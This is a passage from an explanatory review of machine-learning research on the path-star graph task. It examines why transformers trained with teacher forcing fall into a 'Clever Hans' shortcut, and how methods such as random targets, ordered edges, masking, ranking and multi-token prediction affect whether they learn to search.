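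The graphs were very large for this literature. One had 5,000 arms of five nodes, another had 10,000 arms of six, and the largest had 10,000 arms of ten, or 90,001 nodes in total. Picking an arm at random would be right at most one time in 5,000.

In the first-step-only test, Noroozizadeh and colleagues kept the edge examples but removed every arm node after the first step from the loss. The transformer still learned to choose the first step for targets it had not trained on, with perfect accuracy on some graphs and accuracy far above chance on the others. Mamba, the recurrent network, also succeeded. On the largest graph, the first step is eight backward lookups from the target. All the arms in a graph had the same length, so the model had no shorter arms to learn from first. Training and test arms shared no nodes except the start, so the model could not reuse pieces of paths it had seen.

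| Where the graph is | After training on whole arms | After training on the first step alone |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | about chance | about chance |
| In the weights | up to 100 percent | up to 100 percent |

In both versions, a model trained on the first step alone succeeds or fails just as it does when trained on whole arms. In the memorised version, the first step can be learned by itself, which was not true of the task used in the earlier test for interference. The memorised version's edge examples also include forward lookups, such as 9 after 3, which make up the Clever Hans cheat. The models learned these lookups and still learned the first step. This is evidence against interference in the memorised task, though a lookup in the weights may work quite differently from a lookup in the prompt.

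The backward edges were essential on the large graphs. When the edge examples ran only from the start outwards, the model struggled to write arms in either direction. With only backward edges, it could write some arms from the target to the start, but not from the start to the target. Language models often fail to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one they learned it in, a problem known as the reversal curse. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that missing backward edges either damage how the model stores the graph or make the graph harder to retrieve.

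### Why memorising makes the first step easy

The model learns each lookup separately from the backward edges, but that alone doesn't seem to explain its success. It still has to combine up to eight lookups with no feedback on the intermediate results, which should be very hard if networks store facts in the way usually assumed.

In that picture, which researchers call associative memory, a network represents each node by a list of numbers, its embedding, and the embeddings carry no information about the graph. The edges are in a separate matrix W that works as a lookup table. If Φ(u) is the embedding of node u, the score for v as its neighbour is

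$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^{T}\, W\, \Phi(v)$$

The score is high only if an edge joins the two nodes. The model has to use the table repeatedly to get from the target to the first step.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that their models store the graph differently, in what they call geometric memory. In its simplest form there is no separate table, and the score depends on how closely the embeddings themselves line up:

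$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$$

Nodes that are several edges apart can then have similar embeddings, even if they never appeared together in training. Suppose a model has memorised the small graph from before and placed nodes 3, 9 and 4 near (1, 0) and nodes 1, 8 and 2 near (0, 1). Given the target 4, it has to choose between 3 and 1 as the first step. The dot product of the embeddings of 4 and 3 is about 1, and that of 4 and 1 is about 0, so the model chooses 3. This takes one comparison, however long the arm is.

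The trained models do have embeddings of this kind. On the large graphs, each target's embedding was closer to that of the first node on its own arm than to those of the first nodes on other arms, including arms that were not among the path examples. The pattern also appeared in models trained only on single edges. With further training, such a model could learn to find paths, but its accuracy soon fell again. The researchers attribute this drop to the damage that further training does to stored facts.

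In a control experiment, Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at their random starting values so that the model could not arrange them by arm. The model had the same edge examples, in both directions, and trained for 50,000 passes through the data, but it never learned the task. This is good evidence that the embeddings matter and that knowing the individual lookups is not enough, although the researchers call it preliminary.

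It is less clear why the geometry forms, as the paper's title states. A lookup table would fit the edges equally well, take up no more space on graphs like these, and be quicker to learn. On a tiny path-star graph, a wide network could learn the table in two training steps but needed about 100 to form the geometry. The paper partly explains this using powers of the adjacency matrix A, which records which nodes share an edge. The entries of Aᵏ count the routes of k edges between each pair of nodes, and as k grows, a few patterns in A (its top eigenvectors) dominate. Networks trained on single edges tend to build their embeddings from these patterns, and so pick up information about distant nodes. In very simple networks this happens even without a limit on the size of the embeddings, but nobody has fully explained why.

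Noroozizadeh and colleagues think Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument fails here for the memorised task, because even if the model quickly learns the cheat, the first step is no longer too hard to learn from the remaining supervision. A shortcut that covers the rest of the arm is therefore not enough to cause failure. This result is compatible with absorption, which is only the claim that the later nodes matter when the first step is too hard to learn alone.

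The researchers warn against applying conclusions from one version of the task to the other. A model that memorises one graph can learn an arrangement of its nodes over the whole of training, but a model given a new graph in each prompt has to work out any such arrangement while processing that prompt.

Not every graph seems to allow a useful arrangement, either. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers trained to predict whether a path joins two nodes were nearly perfect on grids but failed to generalise on graphs made up of separate chains. The paper's explanation is that a grid fits into a space of few dimensions where connected nodes are easy to recognise, while a set of separate chains probably does not. This is hard to reconcile with the memorised path-star task, because removing the start node from a path-star graph leaves a set of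 separate chains. The two experiments differ in other ways, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that the shape of the graph is only part of the explanation.

### A graph task that is hard without any shortcut

If learning to search is hard in itself, models should also fail on graph tasks that have no easy tokens. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies such a task, in which the model has to tell whether a graph is one ring of 2n nodes or two separate rings of n nodes each. The answer is a single label, so teacher forcing gives the model no earlier answer tokens, and there is no path to continue.

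They measure the difficulty by the "globality degree", the smallest number of input tokens that a model has to look at together to get any useful information about the answer, given how often each token occurs in the input. When the degree is low, a few tokens already allow better guesses than chance, which gives a network a starting point that it lacks when the degree is high.

In the ring task, Abbe and colleagues show that any set of fewer than n edges carries no information about the answer, because it can't contain a complete ring and its edges are distributed the same way in both kinds of graph. A set of n edges is almost as uninformative, because it rarely forms a complete ring. Two rings of three nodes have six edges in total, and only 2 of the 20 possible sets of three edges form a complete ring. With two rings of ten nodes, only 2 of the 184,756 possible sets of ten edges do.

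From this they prove that, as the rings grow, gradient descent fails to do even slightly better than chance if network size and training length grow only polynomially with n. The theorem assumes that each training step uses the entire distribution of graphs, not a sample, so more data would not help. Training therefore fails on this graph task even though there is no shortcut, and the symptom view is correct only if such failures are possible.

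Something similar probably holds for the first step on a path-star graph, since a model has to combine more edges to connect the target to one of the start's neighbours when the arm is longer. But this is an extrapolation. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* gives a reason for tasks to get harder as graphs grow, whereas the path-star models already fail when the arms have five nodes. And as *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out, the original arguments rely on transformers in which every position can use information from every other. Extending them to left-to-right models is an open problem.

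The same 2025 paper notes that parity is hard when measured by sensitivity but not when measured by globality. It is as sensitive as a function can be, but its globality is low because the number of ones determines the answer. In Hu and colleagues' graphs, every node label occurs equally often whatever the bits are, so counting tokens doesn't help, and a model has to combine information about every bit. Parity in graph form is therefore hard by both measures.

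Globality also leads to a prediction, stated in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, that a model that writes intermediate steps should be able to learn a task of high globality if and only if each step depends on a small, fixed number of tokens. Writing the arm backwards from the target meets this condition because each node takes one lookup. Nearly all of Bachmann and Nagarajan's models learned the task that way. Abbe and colleagues found that giving a model room for intermediate steps is not enough; the training also has to break the problem into parts that the model can learn.

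## Can the skill be learned while the shortcut stays available?

In 2025, Frydenlund made small changes to the path-star task to test whether the Clever Hans cheat is enough by itself to stop models learning the first step. Several of the changes left teacher forcing and the cheat in place, and models still learned to choose the right arm, so the cheat alone does not prevent this learning. These experiments are the main evidence for the symptom view.

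### Too much help on the wrong problem

Frydenlund observes that a model gets supervision from three sources during training: the target tokens, the earlier answer tokens that teacher forcing supplies, and the prompt. Teacher forcing and the edge list are harmless separately, but together they make the cheat possible. Frydenlund calls such supervision adulterated. Teaching a model to count by showing it 1, 2, 3, 4 in order has the same flaw, because the model can learn which number follows which without counting anything.

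The explanation so far is the absorption account, but Frydenlund disagrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan about the remedy. Frydenlund holds that a model needs the task broken into subtasks, and that a task designer can do this without removing the shortcut.

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that a simple recurrent network can learn any task, such as parity, that breaks down efficiently into steps that each depend on a small part of the input, as long as the training sequence includes the intermediate results. Most of Frydenlund's changes, by contrast, only vary the problems that the model practises on.

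### The unmodified task

Frydenlund trained small, eight-layer left-to-right transformers, each on 100 million fresh graphs with two to five arms, and ran each setting with five random seeds. A run counted as a success if the model wrote more than 95 percent of arms correctly on new graphs. Frydenlund also recorded which runs beat chance by more than 10 percentage points, which a model can do only by sometimes working out the first step.

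The task was easier than the original because the prompt gave the start and target before the edges and there were only as many labels as nodes. Even so, the smallest graph, with nine nodes, allows about 15 billion prompts, and a model was trained on less than 1 percent of them.

Without further changes, all 40 runs on arms of five or seven nodes failed. In 39 of them, the model's accuracy was at chance on the first step and perfect on the nodes just after it. The remaining run did not learn even the shortcut. A more recent paper, *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), reports the same failure for an ordinary left-to-right model on five arms of five nodes.

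### Practising on shorter searches

One of Frydenlund's changes was the random target from the test of the sensitivity conjecture. During training, the target could be any node of the correct arm after the start, but the model still had to write out the whole arm under teacher forcing. In the arm 7-3-9-4, the target might be 3 (the first step), 9 (one backward lookup from the first step) or 4 (two lookups from it). In testing, the target was always the end of the arm.

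Varying the target's position could help because each lookup the model learns then lowers the loss. With two arms of five nodes and a target equally likely to be any of four nodes, a model that guesses has an average loss of 0.69 on the first step. The average falls to 0.52 once the model learns to recognise a target that is itself the first step, then to 0.35 with one working backward lookup, 0.17 with two and zero with three. If the target is always at the end of the arm, the loss stays at 0.69 until all three lookups work together.

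On arms of five nodes, 16 of 20 runs succeeded. On arms of seven nodes, 12 of 20 did.

Frydenlund also varied the length of the arms from one graph to the next, keeping all arms within a graph the same length. The shortest arms had two nodes, so the target was the first step. With lengths from two to five, all 20 runs succeeded. The test graphs had the same mix of lengths, but on two-arm graphs, a model that guessed whenever the arms had the longest length would have scored only 87.5 percent. The successful models must therefore have learned the longest arms too. With lengths from two to seven, only 4 of 20 runs succeeded.

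By contrast, no run succeeded when the number of arms varied but every arm had five nodes. Graphs with fewer arms need just as many backward lookups, so they give the model no shorter searches to practise on. When varied training data did help, variety alone was probably not the reason.

According to Frydenlund, random targets and mixed lengths give the model the same set of shorter searches, and the only difference is that with random targets the model also writes the nodes after the target, which is trivial with the cheat. If so, it is odd that random targets did so much better on seven-node arms. But mixed lengths also change the size of the edge list and the position of the target in the answer, and either could contribute to the gap.

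In all these runs, every node after the first step could still be found with a single forward lookup. So a model can learn the search while the cheat is still available. The results also count against interference strong enough to prevent learning altogether. They don't rule out absorption, because the shorter searches may only have replaced practice lost to the cheat.

### Putting the edges in order

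Ordered edge lists, in which each arm's edges run from start to end among those of the other arms, helped for a different reason. For the small graph with arms 7-3-9-4 and 7-1-8-2, the list might be

7→3, 7→1, 3→9, 1→8, 9→4, 8→2

When a left-to-right transformer reaches 3→9 in this list, it has already processed 7→3, so it can record that 9 belongs to the arm that begins with 3. When it reaches 9→4, it can record the same about 4. By the end of the list, the model can have linked the target to its first step without the two separate rules that a fully shuffled list requires.

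With ordered edges, 18 of 20 runs succeeded on arms of five nodes and 8 of 20 on arms of seven. In Frydenlund's plot of training on one of these versions, accuracy on the first step rises while accuracy on the later nodes stays the same. Frydenlund infers that the successful models kept using the cheat for those nodes, since switching methods should have disturbed accuracy on them. This is plausible but indirect, because a model could switch without a visible drop.

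The ordered version includes no shorter searches. Every target is at the end of a full-length arm, and the model can still use the cheat to predict the later nodes, so it learns the search from the first step alone. This seems to conflict with Frydenlund's conclusion that subtask decomposition is necessary for learning the task. Decomposition is evidently unnecessary when the edges are in order, though it may be necessary when they are shuffled. Frydenlund treats the two difficulties as separate, partly because ordering the edges and hiding some of the answer tokens worked better together than either did alone.

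The result also weakens the argument that the cheat leaves too little signal to learn from, because one token was enough once the model could pass information along each arm in one direction.

### Training on trees

Frydenlund also trained models on graphs whose arms branch and tested them on ordinary path-star graphs. This is weaker evidence that models can learn despite the cheat, because branching removes the cheat for some tokens.

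Suppose the correct arm has the edges 7→3, 3→9, 3→5 and 9→4, and the target is 4. The model has to write out the whole arm, one branch at a time, with the target's branch last, so the answer is 7, 3, 5, 9, 4. Two edges leave 3, so after writing 3 the model has to work out which of 9 and 5 leads to the target and write the other one. A single backward lookup from 4 shows that 9 does. After 5, the cheat gives no next node because no edge leaves 5, and the model has to go back to 9.

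Frydenlund calls these graphs split trees. At most two edges leave any node after the start, and only nodes on the way to the target can branch. Each branching point works like the start of a smaller path-star graph with two arms. The training graphs were 90 percent split trees and 10 percent path-star graphs. All 20 runs succeeded on arms of five nodes, and 12 of 20 succeeded on arms of seven.

A second kind of tree, which allowed up to four branches at a node, worked much less well. Only 8 of 20 runs succeeded on arms of five nodes and 1 of 20 on arms of seven, although most of the failed runs beat chance by more than 10 points. These trees also interrupt the cheat, so interrupting it doesn't by itself explain why split trees succeeded.

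Frydenlund's explanation is that the wider trees can have several correct answers. If three branches lead away from the target, the model may write them in any order, so training teaches it to divide its probability evenly among them. A model that fails the original task also divides its probability evenly among the branches at the first step. Training on the wider trees may therefore have taught the model the behaviour it was meant to correct.

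Huang and colleagues also found that branching matters. With more data or a larger model, ordinary next-token training improved on a binary-tree version of the task but not on the star.

### Choosing an arm or reconstructing it?

If the model only needs to choose an arm, writing down facts about every arm first should make the choice easier. Frydenlund tested this with scratchpads, intermediate notes that a model learns to write before its answer. For each arm, the model wrote the node next to the start and the node at the far end. In the small graph, these pairs are 1-2 and 3-4. A model given the target 4 then only has to find the pair that contains 4 and read off the 3.

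The four versions differed in whether the near or the far node came first and in which of the two determined the order of the pairs. Frydenlund ran each version 20 times on arms of five nodes. Only 4 of the 80 runs succeeded, all on graphs with two arms.

The models could identify the ends of the arms, since the near nodes have an edge from the start and the far nodes appear in only one edge. The models also learned to put one set or the other in numerical order. But they could not match the near nodes to the far nodes. On graphs with four arms, they paired the first node correctly about 1 time in 4, the second about 1 in 3 and the third about 1 in 2, and got the last one right by elimination. When Frydenlund supplied the correct pairs, every run went on to choose the right arm.

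Following an arm from its near end to its far end involves no choice, because only one edge leaves each node along the way. On a five-node arm this takes three lookups, and the model has to do them all before it writes anything. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part of the path-star task is reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges, not planning. If that is right, success or failure on the task is weak evidence of whether a method helps language models plan. Frydenlund advises against using the task to test this.

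A different scratchpad worked. When models listed all the nodes of the correct arm in numerical order, all 20 runs on five-node arms succeeded. Both kinds of scratchpad involved sorting, but the pairs only required a model to connect the arm's two ends. Listing all the nodes gave it shorter searches to learn from, because some nodes are one lookup from the target and others are two or three away.

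The model's failure to learn the pairs also shows that more training on the hard step is not enough. On a graph with four arms, the model had to work out three pairings of equal length instead of one first step, and it learned none of them. This fits the symptom view, since the cheat cannot predict a pair whose nodes share no edge. However, the evidence is not entirely clear, because sorting and elimination are shortcuts too, and Frydenlund remarks that they also seem to have prevented learning.

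### Search on more varied graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that transformers can learn to search a much wider range of graphs. Their models received a list of edges, a start and a goal, and had to name the next node on a path to the goal. In effect, the models were trained on the first step alone, so there were no later answer tokens to predict with the shortcut.

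They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps that a model must search from the start to find the goal. On a path-star graph, this is the number of edges in an arm. They trained models on three kinds of graph:

- Naive graphs had random edges. The lookahead was usually one or two, and above six it was extremely rare.
- Star graphs were path-star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms.
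- Balanced graphs began with several chains of similar length leaving the start. Saparov and colleagues then added a chain leading into the start and some extra nodes with random connections, so that a model could not find the answer by counting the edges at each node. Every lookahead was equally common.

Saparov and colleagues trained each model on 883 million fresh examples, with at most 41 nodes per graph. The model trained on naive graphs was unreliable at larger lookaheads, even ones in its training data. The researchers attribute this to how rarely those lookaheads appeared. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs and less well on naive ones. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three types. When the researchers limited the balanced training graphs to a lookahead of 12, the model could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing larger.

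Saparov and colleagues then examined how the balanced models worked. For each node, the models recorded other nodes that it could reach. Each layer merged the records of connected nodes, so the distance covered could double from one layer to the next. The researchers found this method at work in almost all the examples they checked. This is good evidence that the models had learned to search and were not relying on an unnoticed shortcut.

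Frydenlund attributes the contrast with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results to the mix of lengths and shapes, which gave these models shorter searches to train on. The comparison with the first-step-only experiments on path-star graphs also supports this explanation. The cheat was absent in both cases, but models failed when every arm had the same length and succeeded when lengths varied.

But the experiments also differed in other ways. Saparov and colleagues' main models could use information from later positions as well as earlier ones, which makes shuffled edges easier to handle. They also used a different optimiser and received far more training than Frydenlund's. Frydenlund notes that varied graphs still permit the cheat. This is true of Frydenlund's own mixed-length runs, but the cheat doesn't help a model that outputs a single node, as Saparov and colleagues' models do. Their success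 therefore cannot show that a model can learn the skill while the cheat is available.

### Larger graphs

None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew. The table gives the number of successful runs out of five for graphs with two, three, four and five arms, in that order. A dash marks a setting without results.

| Change to training | 5 nodes per arm | 7 nodes per arm | 9 nodes per arm |
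|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | – |
| Random target | 5 / 5 / 4 / 2 | 5 / 4 / 1 / 2 | – |
| Mixed lengths, up to the number shown | 5 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 3 / 1 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Edges of each arm in order | 5 / 5 / 5 / 3 | 5 / 3 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / – / – |
| Split trees | 5 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 3 / 5 / 1 / 3 | 4 / 0 / 0 / 0 |

When random targets were combined with mixed lengths of up to nine nodes, 8 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 3 of 20 for mixed lengths alone. On arms of 12 nodes, no run succeeded with either ordered edges or split trees.

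Some of these runs might have succeeded with more training. All 20 split-tree runs on seven-node arms beat chance by more than 10 points, although only 12 reached 95 percent. Depth may also matter, because a model with eight layers can do one lookup per layer on arms of seven nodes, but on arms of nine it probably needs something like the doubling method that Saparov and colleagues found. Frydenlund does not know whether that method is harder to learn. Neither explanation accounts well for the poor results with four or five arms of seven nodes.

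The cheat was present in most of these runs, but it may not explain the decline, because Saparov and colleagues saw a similar decline without it. They trained eight-layer models 14 times for each maximum graph size, and the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Frydenlund reads their plot as showing a share below 20 percent for graphs of more than 40 nodes. Larger models did not learn more reliably, and left-to-right models had the same trouble. Training models to carry out the search in written steps did not solve the problem either.

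Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, found a related limit in models trained to find shortest paths. The models did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed on routes longer than those in training. Extra computation while answering improved their performance but did not fix this failure. Frydenlund's models failed even on lengths they had trained on, so the two failures may have different causes.

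The decline is therefore weak evidence that the cheat blocks learning. But given the decline, Frydenlund's successes do not show that subtask decomposition removes the whole difficulty.

### The dispute over random targets

Hu and colleagues had already tried nearly the same change as Frydenlund's random targets, without success. One of their baselines replaced the target with a node from the middle of the arm. Another put a stretch of nodes from the end of the arm into the prompt, which should also shorten the search. Both performed poorly on graphs with two or five arms of five nodes and on graphs with two arms of 20. Hu and colleagues suspect that the easy shortcuts left the models with too little training signal to develop useful representations, an explanation close to the absorption view.

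Frydenlund attributes the conflict to the original experimental settings, which used a fixed set of one million training graphs, 100 possible labels, and inputs that listed the start and target after the edges. In those settings, training with random targets succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs on graphs with five-node arms, compared with 16 of 20 in the new settings. One run succeeded with each of two, three and four arms, and none succeeded with five. A researcher who tried each number of arms once could easily have concluded that the method doesn't work.

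Frydenlund also points out that nobody can tune a model's training settings on a task where every attempt scores at chance. The version with ordered edges was learnable, so Frydenlund chose the settings on that version and used them for the other experiments.

This is a reasonable explanation, but Hu and colleagues' settings differed from those Frydenlund tested. They used 50 labels and, according to their appendix, eight million examples for each graph shape, eight times as many as in Frydenlund's rerun. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which compares several training methods on the path-star task, states that Hu and colleagues generated fresh graphs for every batch, which would rule out a fixed training set as the problem. But Hu and colleagues' own description gives a number of examples and 100 passes through the data, which suggests that the set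 was fixed. Frydenlund's rerun also changed three settings at once, so it does not show which of them caused the problem.

The choice of targets may also matter. Frydenlund drew them from every node after the start, including the end of the arm, while Hu and colleagues drew their replacements only from the nodes between the start and the end. Their description is unclear about whether these examples replaced the originals or were added to them. If they replaced them, the models never trained on a full-length search and first encountered one in the test. This would not explain why the other baseline failed, because its prompts kept the original target.

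Neither result settles the question. Frydenlund's 16 successes show that random targets can work while the cheat is available, and a failure under other settings doesn't change that. But the drop from 16 to 3 shows that results depend heavily on details unrelated to the cheat or subtask decomposition.

### Could the cheat still slow learning down?

The weaker version of the absorption argument is that a model that learns the first step with the cheat available might have learned it sooner without it. Frydenlund's account of training with random targets and mixed lengths suggests this too. The cheat predicts every node after the first step, so each training example provides only one useful prediction, however long the arm is. Frydenlund compares this to training a language model on a single token from each text, and suggests that the waste may explain why random targets and mixed lengths had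 limited success.

Interference could also delay learning. Random targets make this testable because models can learn that version of the task. An experimenter could use the same graphs and random targets to train one group of models on whole arms and another on only the first step, then compare how many examples each group needs. If the second group learned faster, that would suggest that learning the cheat interferes with learning the intended skill. Frydenlund trained only on whole arms, and the models of Saparov and colleagues differ from Frydenlund's in too many ways to serve as the second group.

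## When training removes the shortcut, is that why it works?

Under several training methods, a model can no longer fit the training signal with the Clever Hans cheat alone, though some of them leave the cheat available. Models trained with these methods often learn to choose the right arm. But like teacherless training, the methods also give the model shorter searches to practise on, so their success does not show which change mattered.

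### Three ways to make one lookup insufficient

With token masking, Frydenlund kept an ordinary left-to-right model but hid or replaced some of the earlier answer tokens, whereas teacherless training hides all of them. In the arm 7-3-9-4, a blank or a random node might replace 3 when the model has to predict 9. If the random node is 8, a forward lookup gives 2, which is wrong, so training directly penalises the shortcut. Frydenlund thought blanks and random nodes might have different benefits, but found only minor differences. Both made the task learnable on small graphs but worked less well as the arms became longer or more numerous.

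Ranking-into-the-future, also from Frydenlund, leaves the input alone and changes the target. At every position the model gives each node a score, and training pushes the scores into the order in which the rest of the arm appears. After 7, the score of 3 should be above that of 9, and 9 above 4. Each pair of nodes adds a loss of

$$\max(0,\ 1 - (\sigma_j - \sigma_k))$$

where σⱼ is the score of the node that comes sooner and σₖ that of the one that comes later. If 3 scores 2.0 and 9 scores 1.6, the pair adds 0.6, and it stops adding anything once the gap reaches 1. The method also ranks every node of the correct arm above all the others, here 1, 8 and 2. Early trials showed that this part was crucial. It bears directly on the first step, because a model that fails the task gives 3 and 1 equal scores.

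Frydenlund found that ranking did better than two simpler ways of predicting the rest of the arm. One gives the remaining nodes equal probability, and the other gives later nodes less weight. Since ranking uses the same order as the second method and works, Frydenlund suspects that the second method did worse because its decreasing weights left the distant nodes with almost no influence on training.

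Multi-token prediction adds output layers, called heads, that predict tokens further ahead. With k heads, the loss at position t is

$$L_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \ln p_m(x_{t+m} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

so all the heads work from the same prefix. Setting k to 1 gives next-token prediction. The extra heads can also speed up text generation, and developers of large language models now use them widely. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, lists DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way.

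The table shows what each method adds on the small example graph, where the target is 4.

| Training | Answer tokens visible | Node to predict or rank | Backward lookups from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of these methods | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Masking | 7, blank | 9 | 1 |
| Masking | 7, blank, blank | 4 | 0 |
| Ranking | 7 | 9 and 4, above the other arm | 1 and 0 |
| Two-token prediction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The shorter searches are hard to avoid, because the simplest way to find 9 without seeing 3 is to step back from 4. Frydenlund explains the success of all three methods this way.

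Only blanks that begin at the first step produce exact, shorter versions of the original problem. If the model can see the first step but not the node after it, it can follow two edges forward instead of working backwards. Frydenlund is unsure whether learning to do that helps with the first step.

Masking is also the only one of the three methods that removes anything. Under multi-token prediction, the head that predicts the next token trains exactly as before, and after 3 it can still find 9 with one forward lookup. If the model learns to search anyway, it cannot be because the cheat is gone. Someone who believes in absorption can reply that the other heads restore the lost signal, because they need a search to predict 9. That is a fair reply, but it no longer implies that the cheat has to be removed.

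### Predicting two tokens ahead

Huang and colleagues compared next-token and multi-token prediction on graphs with two arms of five nodes. They averaged three runs for each setting and tested every model by having it write the path one token at a time with its first head. Predicting two tokens ahead was enough for 100 percent accuracy with 500,000 training graphs, while next-token prediction stayed at 50 percent. The pattern was similar when they varied model size instead of the amount of data.

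One extra token is enough, even though the first step on a five-node arm is three backward lookups from the target. The second head trains at every position along the arm. From the start node, it has to predict a node two lookups from the target; from the first step, a node one lookup away; and from the next node, the target itself, which the model can copy from the prompt. The second head therefore covers every shorter search, though at different positions. The prediction from the first step may not train backward lookup, because the model could also follow two edges forward.

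Huang and colleagues trained a standard transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters on a million graphs, each with five arms of five nodes. With next-token prediction, it reached 97 percent accuracy on the training graphs and 20 percent on new ones, which is chance. With three-token prediction, it reached 100 percent on both.

They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much information each position takes from the others, as the model predicted the first step. The next-token model attended mainly to the start node, in its last two layers. The three-token model attended heavily to the target, mostly in its third and fourth layers, which fits a backward search. But the maps are averages over eight attention heads and 544 examples, and they show only where the model got information, not how it used it.

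### The binary-tree test

Huang and colleagues tested whether multi-token prediction works only by getting around the cheat. They replaced the star with a binary tree, where two edges leave every node along the path, so no single forward lookup gives the next node. Next-token prediction now improved with more data or a larger model. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model.

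They conclude that next-token prediction begins to learn planning once the cheat is gone, and that multi-token prediction must do more than bypass the cheat.

The evidence for the first conclusion is weak, because the tree adds shorter searches as well as removing the shortcut. Suppose the path is 7, 3, 9, 4, and the wrong turns are 1 instead of 3, 5 instead of 9, and 6 instead of 4. After 9, the model has to choose between 4 and 6, and 4 is the target given in the prompt. After 3, it has to choose between 9 and 5, which takes one backward lookup. After 7, it has to choose between 3 and 1, which takes two. Ordinary next-token training on a tree therefore includes all the shorter searches that masking or an extra head adds to the star.

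A model that guesses at every branch of this tree has a loss of 3 × ln 2, or 2.08. Recognising the target removes 0.69, learning one backward lookup removes another 0.69, and learning to combine two removes the rest. On the star, however, a model with the cheat has a loss of 0.69 that does not fall until both lookups work together. The symptom view would predict the improvement on trees if the model lacks shorter searches, but absorption would predict it too.

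Removing the shortcut probably doesn't fully explain why the training works, since most models trained on Frydenlund's wider trees failed even though those trees also interrupt the shortcut.

The next-token models also may not have been searching. Huang and colleagues point out that a tree of fixed shape allows only a limited number of problems, so a large enough model could memorise them all and score perfectly on the test. They give 500,000 samples and 10.65 million parameters as an example of when this might happen. Both of their tree experiments reach that range, since one varied the data with a 16-million-parameter model and the other varied the model size with a million samples. They therefore consider the comparison more meaningful when data or model size is limited, which is also where multi-token prediction had its largest advantage.

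The second conclusion is better supported. Neither kind of training can use the cheat on a tree, so something else must explain the gap between them. On the tree too, the extra heads give a model more than one chance to learn each lookup. But the result does not show how much of the gain on the star comes from avoiding the cheat, because the two graphs differ in what a model can learn from them as well as in whether the cheat is possible.

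### Countdown and 3-SAT

Huang and colleagues tried the same comparison on two puzzles that don't involve following a path. In Countdown, the model has to combine some numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 23 from 14, 83, 88 and 91 by writing 83 − 14 = 69, 91 − 88 = 3 and 69 ÷ 3 = 23. In their 3-SAT problems, it has to choose true or false for each of seven variables so that 45 conditions all hold.

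The table gives test accuracy in percent, by the number of tokens that the model learned to predict.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The gain is very large on 3-SAT and under five points on Countdown, but Countdown results vary a lot between set-ups. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports 33.1 percent for next-token prediction, and 39.2, 49.7 and 57.3 percent with one, four and eight extra tokens.

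These results show that predicting further ahead is useful outside graph puzzles, but they don't isolate a shortcut. One may well exist in 3-SAT. Seven variables allow 128 assignments, and if the 45 conditions are random, they leave an average of only about 0.3 assignments that work. A solvable problem will usually have very few solutions, so the first few correct values nearly determine the others. A model given those values by teacher forcing may predict the later ones easily and never learn to work out the first. The extra heads would avoid this shortcut, but they would also provide more training on the hard part, as they do on the star graph.

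### Why a second head helps on the smallest star

Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical account of the difference, for a transformer with two layers and a star with two arms of three nodes. One of their examples has the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, with start 3 and target 0. The prompt lists the edges, then the target, then the start:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
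|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

At position 10, the model has to predict the first step, 6. It can do so with one backward lookup from 0, and the two layers can divide the work as follows.

1. In layer 1, every position attends to the one just before it and copies its token. Position 10 now holds 0, the target. Position 4, where the edge 6→0 ends, now holds 6.
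2. In layer 2, position 10 uses the 0 to find other places where 0 occurs. There are two, positions 4 and 9. A negative weight excludes position 9, which is only the prompt's mention of the target.
3. Position 10 attends to position 4 and reads the 6 that layer 1 copied there.

Huang and colleagues give weights that do this and prove that the loss on the first step shrinks towards zero as the weights grow, so the two-layer model can represent the solution. But the same weights get the next token wrong. When the model has written 6 and has to predict 0, layer 1 still copies the target, layer 2 still finds the edge 6→0, and the output is 6 again. As the weights grow, the loss on that token increases, while its gradient, the signal that would correct the weights, nearly vanishes. Their stated bound on the total loss can therefore hold only if it leaves this token out. The circuit the theory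 describes solves the hard token but fails on the one the cheat would solve, so it is only part of a working solver.

Two-token prediction gives training a way to find this circuit. The second head has to predict 0 from position 10, and 0 is always at position 9. In the simplified model, this head reads directly from layer 1, so its loss trains layer 1 without passing through layer 2, which has learned nothing yet. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. They prove that under this loss, the weight on "one place back" keeps growing relative to the others until layer 1 attends only there.

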